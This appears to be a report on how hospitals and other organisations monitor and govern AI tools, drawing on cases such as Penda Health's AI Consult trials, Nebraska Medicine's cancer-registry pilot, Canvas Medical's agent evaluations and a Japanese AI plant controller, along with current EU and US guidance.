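As Wang and Wang point out, a monitoring dashboard can reveal a problem but can't provide the staff time, the vendor's cooperation or the authority to fix it. They contrast this with UW Health, a hospital system in Wisconsin that monitored its AI scribe every week. After a change to a note template, the notes' accuracy in documenting diagnosis codes fell from 79% to 35%. The hospital noticed, redesigned the template and retrained its users. A committee with no say over templates or training could only have reported the fall. The case comes from a single hospital, and some of the people who wrote it up worked for the vendor.

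### What the Hebei hospital put in place

Tian argues that hospitals struggle to govern AI because they treat it as a series of temporary projects. During a project, the team can negotiate access to data and ask doctors for feedback. When the money runs out or an enthusiastic doctor leaves, nobody has the authority to keep the data flowing, approve an update or decide whether the tool is still safe. To keep using AI, a hospital therefore needs a permanent owner with a formal mandate, funding that outlasts the project, and data and computing systems that it maintains like any other infrastructure.

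The hospital in Hebei created such an owner, a medical AI laboratory, by formal order before it extended its AI tools to more of its clinical work. The laboratory had three divisions, which handled software development, clinical research and putting the results into practice.

Other arrangements came later, in response to problems, which is how Tian expects much of governance to develop. One AI tool estimated the level of an antidepressant in a patient's blood, but it couldn't read the laboratory's data automatically because systems recorded results in different formats. Staff reconciled the records by hand until the departments agreed on a standard. Another tool suggested cancer treatments. The hospital suspended it temporarily because doctors were unsure how much weight to give its suggestions, then specified that the suggestions were only advice.

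Tian bases this argument on 17 internal documents covering about 18 months. Three AI tools remained in use, and one, which asks patients about their symptoms before an appointment, recorded over 24,000 interactions in five departments. But the study didn't compare these results with those of a hospital that had no permanent owner, or measure whether patients did better. Continued use is also weak evidence of good oversight, since Michigan kept using the original Epic Sepsis Model long after it performed poorly in tests. Tian acknowledges that people in the field often claim governance is valuable but seldom demonstrate it.

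### The word "pilot"

An officially temporary project often has no budget for the years after launch, when monitoring matters. Staff may also tolerate gaps that they would not accept in a permanent system, because they expect someone to fix them before the real launch. If the pilot then quietly becomes routine, those gaps may remain.

OMB's exemption for small federal pilots makes it easier to avoid a review by calling a project a pilot. But pilots don't always get less oversight. Veterans Affairs supervised its scribe pilot more closely than the chat tools it had put into general use. The national hospital surveys don't record whether a model is part of a pilot, so they can't show how often hospitals use the label to avoid a review.

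### Reliance on the vendor's tests

Chang and colleagues found that in 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive models used some from their medical-records software supplier. Nong and colleagues' results suggest that buying a model makes local testing less likely. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that tested their models were more likely to have built their own. This may be partly because a hospital that can build a model also has the staff and data to test one. But a buyer can reasonably assume that a large software company has already tested its product, and that hundreds of hospitals don't need to repeat the work.

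That assumption can become part of a hospital's rules. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI and data rules CIOs won’t leave behind in 2026* describes a health system that plans a quick review for products from "known and trusted vendors" and a full evaluation for higher-risk tools. A hospital with such a rule might well have given Epic's sepsis alarm the quick review, because Epic was already its main software supplier. But familiarity with a vendor is weak evidence that a particular model will work well on the hospital's patients.

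Most of the radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* thought vendors and hospitals should share responsibility for monitoring. One said vendors should not be left "to mark their own homework". Some also asked who should pay, since a radiologist who reports errors gives a private company valuable information for free. Two thought vendors should compensate hospitals, for example with a discount.

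Hospitals that depend on one vendor don't always test less. Among hospitals that used the market-leading records software, 80% had tested most of their models for accuracy, compared with 52% of those that used other software. These hospitals may be larger and richer, or the leading vendor may make its models easier to test. Either way, a hospital's own capacity probably matters more than whether it bought the model.

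### Deadlines before requirements

CMS launched WISeR on time even though Ohio's software was unfinished. There is less direct evidence that hospitals also set deadlines too early, but they did adopt generative AI before there were settled ways to check it.

The share of US hospitals using generative AI built into their records system nearly doubled in a year, from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025 (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). The 2025 figure is only slightly above the 56% expected if every hospital had kept to its plans. Richwine, Everson and Nong write that adoption far exceeded those plans, but their comparison is misleading because it uses a 2025 figure of 77%, which includes separate products that the 2024 survey did not ask about.

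Standards have lagged behind adoption. In December 2025, Everson and colleagues described the science of ensuring that generative AI is safe and effective as still emerging. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a certification for the responsible use of AI only in June 2026 (HIT Consultant, 2026), when most hospitals were already using the technology. Richwine and colleagues think the pace of adoption has probably made it harder to establish good practices and governance, but their study gives no figures on testing.

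### Savings before the cost of checking

Business cases for AI often leave out much of the cost. Wang and Wang cite a review of 117 economic evaluations of AI, of which only 28% reported the cost of introducing the system and 57% the cost of running it. *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence* looked at 19 clinical uses of AI and found that they generally saved money, but that their costs were incompletely reported. *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* says that few evaluations of AI eye screening include the cost of failures, such as poor photographs that a nurse has to retake. Google's clinics in Thailand had this problem with photographs.

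*Governing the attention dividend* proposes a better measure for AI scribes, which is the time they save on documentation minus the time people spend verifying the output. That figure can be positive even when the hospital has no money for checking. Suppose that, after reading and correcting the drafts, doctors save three minutes on each of 1,000 notes a month, or 50 hours. A monthly check of 200 notes takes 17 hours, leaving a net saving of 33 hours. But the doctors gain their 50 hours a few minutes at a time and may use them to go home earlier, so the hospital still has to pay somebody for the 17 hours of checking.

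Wang and Wang describe a study of three Taiwanese hospitals in which real figures show the same difficulty. Software that drafted nurses' handover notes saved an estimated 474 to 981 hours a month and cost between $1,871 and $2,464 a month to run. Even at the highest cost and the lowest saving, each hour saved would cost only about $5. But the researchers didn't treat the value of those hours as money the hospitals could spend, and they didn't directly measure the work of monitoring the software.

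Uber made a similar calculation when it gave one operator the work of two, because the benefit was immediate and the consequences of weaker supervision appeared only later.

Human review need not cancel out the benefit of using AI. In a German eye department, senior doctors continued to review notes written with AI help, and a 12-month controlled study found no significant increase in revisions compared with the control group. Staff who used the AI also became more efficient at documentation.

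### When oversight costs too much

Some organisations have good reason to keep oversight light, because testing delays useful tools as well as harmful ones. At MetroHealth, the Epic model's warning sped up treatment, and another six months of testing could have delayed that improvement by as long.

Whether it is worth delaying a launch for testing depends partly on how soon the hospital would discover a fault without the test. Suppose an alarm has an 80% chance of helping five patients a month and a 20% chance of harming five. If the hospital delayed the launch for a six-month test that was certain to expose a harmful alarm, an average of 24 patients would miss out on that help (0.8 × 5 × 6). If it skipped the test and took three years to notice the harm, an average of 36 patients would suffer (0.2 × 5 × 36), so the test would be worthwhile. If monitoring exposed the fault within a year,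 the average would be only 12, and the test would do more harm than good. The break-even point in this example is two years. A hospital that monitors its tools well can therefore justify a shorter test before launch, but one that skips both testing and monitoring risks harming more patients.

Complaints about slow reviews are common but mostly opinions. In *Stakeholder Perspectives on Health System Readiness for Integrating Artificial Intelligence*, a Saudi health professional warned that a very complicated process for every AI project might slow innovation. Nurses in the studies covered by *Nurses’ Attitudes and Experiences With Generative AI in Clinical Practice* wanted fewer cumbersome approvals but also asked for routine monitoring and clear rules.

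Everson and colleagues provide the best available numbers on delay. Of the hospitals that did all three checks on most of their predictive models, 40% already used generative AI in 2024 and another 40% planned to within a year. Of those that did only one check, 61% already used it and 18% planned to. The similar totals suggest that thorough hospitals adopt the technology somewhat later but in similar proportions. However, hospitals that did none of the checks were the slowest, with 28% already using it, so less testing did not always mean faster adoption. For-profit hospitals may also explain some of the pattern, because they test the most and over half of them were still at the planning stage.

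The time testing takes is a stronger objection for small hospitals, because a test needs the same number of cases whatever the hospital's size. Checking 600 notes for a rare error takes 50 hours, which is half an hour per doctor in a hospital with 100 doctors and ten hours per doctor in a practice with five. A small hospital may also wait years to collect enough sepsis cases to test an alarm. It could share the work with similar hospitals, but it would still have to check a few things itself, such as the alarm's threshold.

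Fewer small hospitals now avoid the problem by not using AI. Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, were still less likely than others to use predictive models in 2025, but Richwine and colleagues found no significant difference in generative AI use after adjusting for other characteristics. Many of these hospitals are therefore adopting AI scribes with little experience of testing any kind of AI.

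Low-risk uses may not need much review. In 2024, 67% of hospitals with predictive models used them for scheduling and 61% for billing, where most errors are easier to correct than a missed case of sepsis. Tian recommends matching oversight to the clinical risk and to how easily the hospital can reverse a change. Routine updates would get a simple approval and major ones a full review. A hospital that follows this advice might test its sepsis alarm thoroughly but its scheduling model very little. It could then appear in the national survey among the hospitals that had not tested most of their models, even though its priorities were sensible.

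It is hard to judge which uses are low-risk before anyone has tested them. Leaders at Veterans Affairs, who wanted to reduce barriers, misjudged the risk of their chat tools. A hospital can make this mistake less likely by classifying each use of a tool separately and occasionally checking how people actually use it. This takes far less work than testing every answer.

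## Do pilots that build oversight first do better?

Pilots that start with oversight seem to find and fix errors sooner, but there is little evidence that this makes them more likely to succeed. The most informative example is Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya that took part in two large studies of an AI adviser. Clinicians with the adviser made fewer errors, especially after managers began to follow up on warnings that clinicians had ignored. A later trial did not show that patients did better.

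### Penda Health's AI adviser

Penda runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship, and often has no specialist to ask. Penda's AI Consult software, described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check the officer's notes for mistakes. Each time the officer finishes a section, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or prescription, the software sends the notes so far to the model. The model returns a colour and, where needed, a reason and a suggestion. Green means it found no problem. Yellow shows a bell that the officer can ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before going on, but the officer need not change the decision.

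Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, who thought a four-month-old boy with a fever had a cold. A yellow alert from the tool pointed out his fast heart rate, so she listened to his chest and heard a sign of a heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed.

With AI Consult, the clinician decides and the AI checks, which reverses the usual roles. If AI Consult misses a mistake, the patient usually gets the same care they would have had without it, whereas an AI scribe's mistake enters the record unless somebody notices it. The design therefore removes some risk before anyone supervises the software. But AI Consult can still give bad advice or false reassurance. When doctors later rated a sample of visits, they found a significant error in 20.5% of the diagnoses and 33.6% of the treatments that AI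 Consult had marked green.

### What Penda did before the launch

Clinicians had to press a button to use an earlier version of Penda's adviser. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 random cases from that version and found no harmful advice, though the true rate could still have been as high as 3%. Clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and the team found that they often ignored good advice. Penda therefore made the next version run automatically.

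Staff then tried to break the new version before it was used with patients. They found that acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check of a half-written section, which produced another red alert, and so on. They also had to decide what deserved a red alert. Missing vital signs did, but the model also raised red alerts for medical history details that Penda's clinicians could not realistically record at every visit. Penda loosened that threshold so people wouldn't learn to ignore the alerts.

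Testing still missed a serious problem. When dozens of clinicians began using AI Consult at once, it slowed down so much that its answers often arrived too late. Penda discovered this by sending staff to watch clinicians at every clinic, then rewrote the software to answer in under three seconds on average.

### The first study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits to 106 clinicians. The software also ran silently for the other half, so the researchers could see which warnings those clinicians would have received.

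A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. In the main period, which began in March, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. At Penda, the tool would prevent about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Those figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. That is a large improvement for such a cheap tool, but treatment errors were still common.

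Some of the improvement may have been in documentation rather than care. The raters saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. A clinician who had always asked about allergies but now wrote down the answer would appear to have improved. The raters also agreed only moderately well on what counted as an error. Visits took longer with AI Consult, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

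OpenAI funded the study, supplied the model, selected the doctors who rated the notes and took part in the analysis, and seven of the 18 researchers worked there. The company presents the project as a way to close the gap between what models can do and how people use them, and it gains commercially if clinics adopt such tools. Random assignment and blind rating protect against some bias, but an independent repeat was worth having.

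### Following up the ignored warnings

At first, AI Consult had little effect on how clinicians handled serious warnings. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, which started at 35–40% whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. An unresolved alert could mean the clinician had not seen it, had not read it or disagreed with it. Penda's reviewers found most of the red alerts were sound.

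In March, Penda began coaching its clinicians. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how to use the tool, and managers contacted those who left many alerts unresolved. Clinicians saw their own rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. Some had been writing up visits after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, too late for a warning about the prescription to help, so Penda asked them to write their notes during the visit.

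The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among the others. Clinicians with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors than their colleagues in the first month, a difference that could have been due to chance, and 13% fewer in the main period. They also triggered fewer red alerts in the first place, which suggests that they were learning from the warnings.

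The coaching probably explains much of the improvement, but Korom and colleagues can't separate its effect from those of the faster software and practice with a new tool. Towards the end, though, the tenth of clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved were getting worse again.

In the first weeks of the pilot, an infant died after coming in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably and Penda was not yet recording who had acknowledged them. In the group without AI, where the tool ran silently, a young adult with chest pain died after it raised red alerts that nobody could see. The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

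### The randomised trial

Four days after the first study ended, a second team began a trial of the same tool at all 16 clinics. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and followed up their patients for 14 days. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help but had no role in the research. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

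| | First study | Later trial |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Nearly 40,000 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |
| Who judged the care | 108 doctors selected by OpenAI | Six Kenyan family doctors |
| Follow-up of ignored warnings | Coaching and individual scores | No added incentives or enforcement |
| Quality of care | Fewer errors of all four kinds | Better diagnoses, treatment plans and notes |
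| Patients' recovery | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The main measure was treatment failure, which included return visits for persistent symptoms, emergency care, missed diagnoses and death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

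Michigan Public reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but before adjustment, eight more patients had a treatment failure in the AI group than in the other group. The adjustment mattered because the two groups were spread differently across the clinics, and raw totals are misleading if some clinics treat sicker people. At one clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585.

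The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers had designed it to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. With about 100 failures in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of 25 or so, and a real improvement of 10 or 20% would be indistinguishable from that variation. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to find a meaningful difference.

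The trial confirmed that clinicians with AI Consult wrote better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans. The expert panel examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged 918 at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians, who were free to disagree with the advice, fully followed it in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and ignored it in 232. The panel thought the clinicians' choice was justified in only 284 of these cases.

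Giving clinicians the final say therefore doesn't guarantee good judgement. Another study of the tool, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), found that clinicians adopted harmful and helpful suggestions at different rates, and called for local safeguards. Training clinicians only to accept more alerts could lead them to accept more bad ones too. Penda would need to track both the good advice that clinicians ignore and the bad advice that they follow.

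The lack of coaching may be one reason the trial found no clear benefit to patients, though the first study also found none, even with coaching. Some clinicians without AI Consult in the trial may also have used it in the first study and remembered what they learned from it, which would have made the trial's groups more alike.

The trial had stronger oversight than most of the failed projects. Research staff called patients on days 3 and 14 instead of waiting for complaints. An independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. The team reported serious events to the board within 48 hours. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious events, including six deaths, to the tool. When a configuration error gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to AI Consult, the team noticed and corrected it quickly.

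Penda had largely decided to keep the tool before these results. After the first study, Robert Korom of Penda told Time, "We probably wouldn’t want our clinicians to be completely without this." That view is reasonable, since the tool costs about four cents a patient and improves the notes. But the case for it still depends on better decisions, and researchers have not yet shown that those decisions make patients healthier.

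### Nebraska Medicine's cancer registry

*The pilot we killed* (Bruce, October 2026) reports that Nebraska Medicine, a hospital system in Omaha, ended a pilot of an AI tool for its cancer registry after accuracy levelled off near 80%. American hospitals that treat cancer must send details of each case to a state registry. Trained registrars extract these details from patients' charts, and Carta Healthcare (2026), which sells software for this work, puts the number of certified registrars worldwide at fewer than 6,000. A hospital with a backlog has a strong reason to want such a tool to work.

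Whether 80% is good enough depends on what it measures and how much work it takes to find the other 20%. If 80% of individual answers are right and a case needs 20 answers, only about 1% of cases would be completely correct (0.8²⁰), assuming errors are independent. The registrar would have to check almost everything, because she wouldn't know which answers were wrong.

Suppose also that finding an answer by hand takes one minute, and that the registrar has to find every wrong answer again by hand. Without AI, 100 answers would take 100 minutes. If checking each AI answer takes 30 seconds, the registrar spends 50 minutes checking and 20 correcting, so the tool saves 30 minutes. If each check takes 48 seconds, the registrar spends 80 minutes checking and 20 correcting, so the tool saves no time. At 80% accuracy, a tool could therefore be useful if it links each answer to the right line in the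 chart, but not if the registrar has to search the chart again.

Nebraska's pilot served its purpose, although the usual counts class it as a failure because the hospital abandoned it. Somebody measured accuracy, noticed that it had stopped improving, and had the authority to end the project. Without those checks, the hospital might have sent wrong data to the registry, where researchers could have used it for years, or kept paying for a tool that made more work for its registrars. Ontario's buyers approved their AI scribes despite poor test results.

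A hospital can stop a pilot too soon, or set a standard that its own staff don't meet. If two registrars agree on only 90% of answers, it makes little sense to demand 98% from software. Before the pilot starts, the hospital can measure how accurate its staff are and decide how close the tool must come by a certain date. Setting that target early makes it harder to excuse poor results later on the grounds that everyone has already put in so much work.

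### An AI agent in the medical record

Penda's staff could judge AI Consult by watching clinicians. A company whose software changes every few weeks also needs a way to compare versions. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how Canvas Medical, which makes a medical-records system, compares versions of its AI agent, Hyperscribe. The agent listens to a visit and drafts entries in the patient's chart, such as a diagnosis or a medication order. It was already in early live use by doctors at medical practices.

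The company collected 823 cases, 736 from real visits and 87 invented. For each one, two clinicians separately compared several of the agent's notes, chose the best and the worst, and wrote a list of weighted requirements, called a rubric. A hypothetical rubric might give three points for recording that the patient's father had depression, two for the new dose of a drug and one for the date of the next visit. A note that got only the father's illness and the date right would score four out of six, or 67%.

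An AI model scored the notes. The company accepted a rubric only if the best note scored higher than the worst in each of three rounds. This excluded rubrics that didn't separate good notes from bad, but may also have excluded cases that the model couldn't score reliably. The clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics, and only about half passed. They found it especially hard to write rubrics for treatment plans, although a wrong plan can do more harm than a badly worded history.

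Before releasing a change, the company ran the new version on all the cases and compared the scores. The first four versions had median scores between 83% and 84%, even though they included new prompts, safeguards and data formats. The fifth, which used newer AI models, scored 95%. The experiments showed that the company's own changes had barely affected the typical score, and that cheaper models could do some of the work without lowering it, which cut costs by 20–30%.

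A median of 95% doesn't rule out bad notes. Even in the later versions, a quarter of the scores were about 80% or lower. The median is also a poor measure of rare errors, because a fault that ruins one note in 100 hardly changes it.

The company received 107 comments from doctors over about three months in late 2025, and these revealed some of those faults. One doctor reported that the agent had recorded the psychiatric problems of a patient's father as the patient's own. The company traced the error to vague instructions about who was speaking. It rewrote the instructions and changed its speech-recognition software, and complaints of this type fell to two. Other doctors found that treatment plans were only a sentence long, or that they couldn't stop a recording they had paused. No rubric would have caught the recording problem, because it had nothing to do with the text of the note.

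The share of comments that reported errors fell from 79% in September to 30% in December. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that the process works. They may be right, but there were only 107 comments over several months, and they came from early users who may have been unusually keen. Doctors who disliked the agent may also have stopped using it, which would have reduced the share of complaints. Shah and colleagues give "Cross-patient data contamination (root cause unclear)" as an example of a problem that needs longer investigation. If information from one patient reached another's chart, that fault could matter more than all the comments about short plans.

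The company developed the agent, paid for the study and employed several of the researchers. Its method required 919 hours of clinicians' work on the rubrics and about $3,600 in computing to test each version. A small practice could never do this for every tool it buys, but a vendor can spread the cost over all its customers. The practice would still need to check a sample of its own notes, as Veterans Affairs did in its scribe pilot.

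### An AI controller at a chemical plant

In early 2022, the control-systems company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let AI run part of a chemical plant in Japan for 35 days. The AI adjusted the valves of a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points. Operators had been setting these valves by hand because conventional automatic control could not do it.

The companies introduced the AI in stages. It learned on a simulator of the plant, and engineers checked its decisions before it controlled any real valves. During the test, the plant's existing safety systems limited what could go wrong, and operators could take over. That fallback was more realistic than Uber's because a distillation column usually changes over minutes rather than seconds, its instruments show when the level or temperature drifts, and the operators already knew how to run it by hand.

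The companies reported that the AI kept the product within its specification and saved energy. The Japanese energy group ENEOS then took over JSR's synthetic-rubber business, and the renamed company, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the AI in 2023 after almost a year of use. All of this comes from the companies, and Yokogawa sells the technology. Continued use is some evidence that the controller worked, since repeated bad batches would have given the plant a strong reason to switch it off, but it doesn't show how often operators had to step in.

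### Does oversight work, or do careful organisations do better?

As with the companies in S&P Global's survey, good oversight may just be a sign of a well-run organisation. Suppose that 100 careful organisations and 100 careless ones each run a pilot, and that oversight makes no difference. Ten of the careful organisations' pilots fail, and 30 of the careless ones' do. If 80 of the careful organisations and 20 of the careless ones have oversight, it will still appear to reduce failures, because 14% of the pilots with oversight fail, compared with 26% of those without.

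Penda was careful. It had used electronic records since 2017, and an earlier reminder system, together with other improvements, had raised the share of care that followed national guidelines from 40% to over 90%. But both of its studies compared clinicians with AI to clinicians without it, so neither tested the effect of oversight. They show that the tool can improve decisions in a well-run network, but not what would happen in a clinic that installed it and left staff to use it on their own.

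The best evidence for oversight itself is the change at Penda in March 2025. The organisation was the same before and after, so its general carefulness can't explain why clinicians began to resolve more warnings. A general improvement in care can't explain it either, because the clinicians without AI Consult didn't change. The faster software could still explain it. A cleaner test would give every clinic the same tool and coach a randomly chosen half.

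The other examples are weaker. Canvas Medical and Yokogawa had no comparison group, and Nebraska's decision is a single case. Companies are also keener to publish successful pilots, which creates a selection problem. Still, in each example people found specific errors or limits because somebody was checking, such as Penda's slow alerts, the father's illness in the wrong patient's history and Nebraska's stalled accuracy. Even careful people would not have known about these without some way to measure or report them.

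### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use such a system must monitor how it works and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

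In the United States, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance for hospitals in September 2025. It recommends that hospitals put somebody in charge of AI, test tools for local use, monitor them afterwards, train staff and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, and hospitals don't need to follow it to keep their accreditation.

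Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published guidance for industry, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, in December 2025. Operational technology means the systems that control physical equipment, such as valves and power lines. The agencies advise operators to consider whether they need AI, to test it before using it on live equipment, and to keep people responsible for safety, with a way to fall back to manual control. These principles are also voluntary. The principles, the hospital guidance and the AI Act do not set a general error rate at which an organisation must switch a system off, so each organisation has to choose its own.
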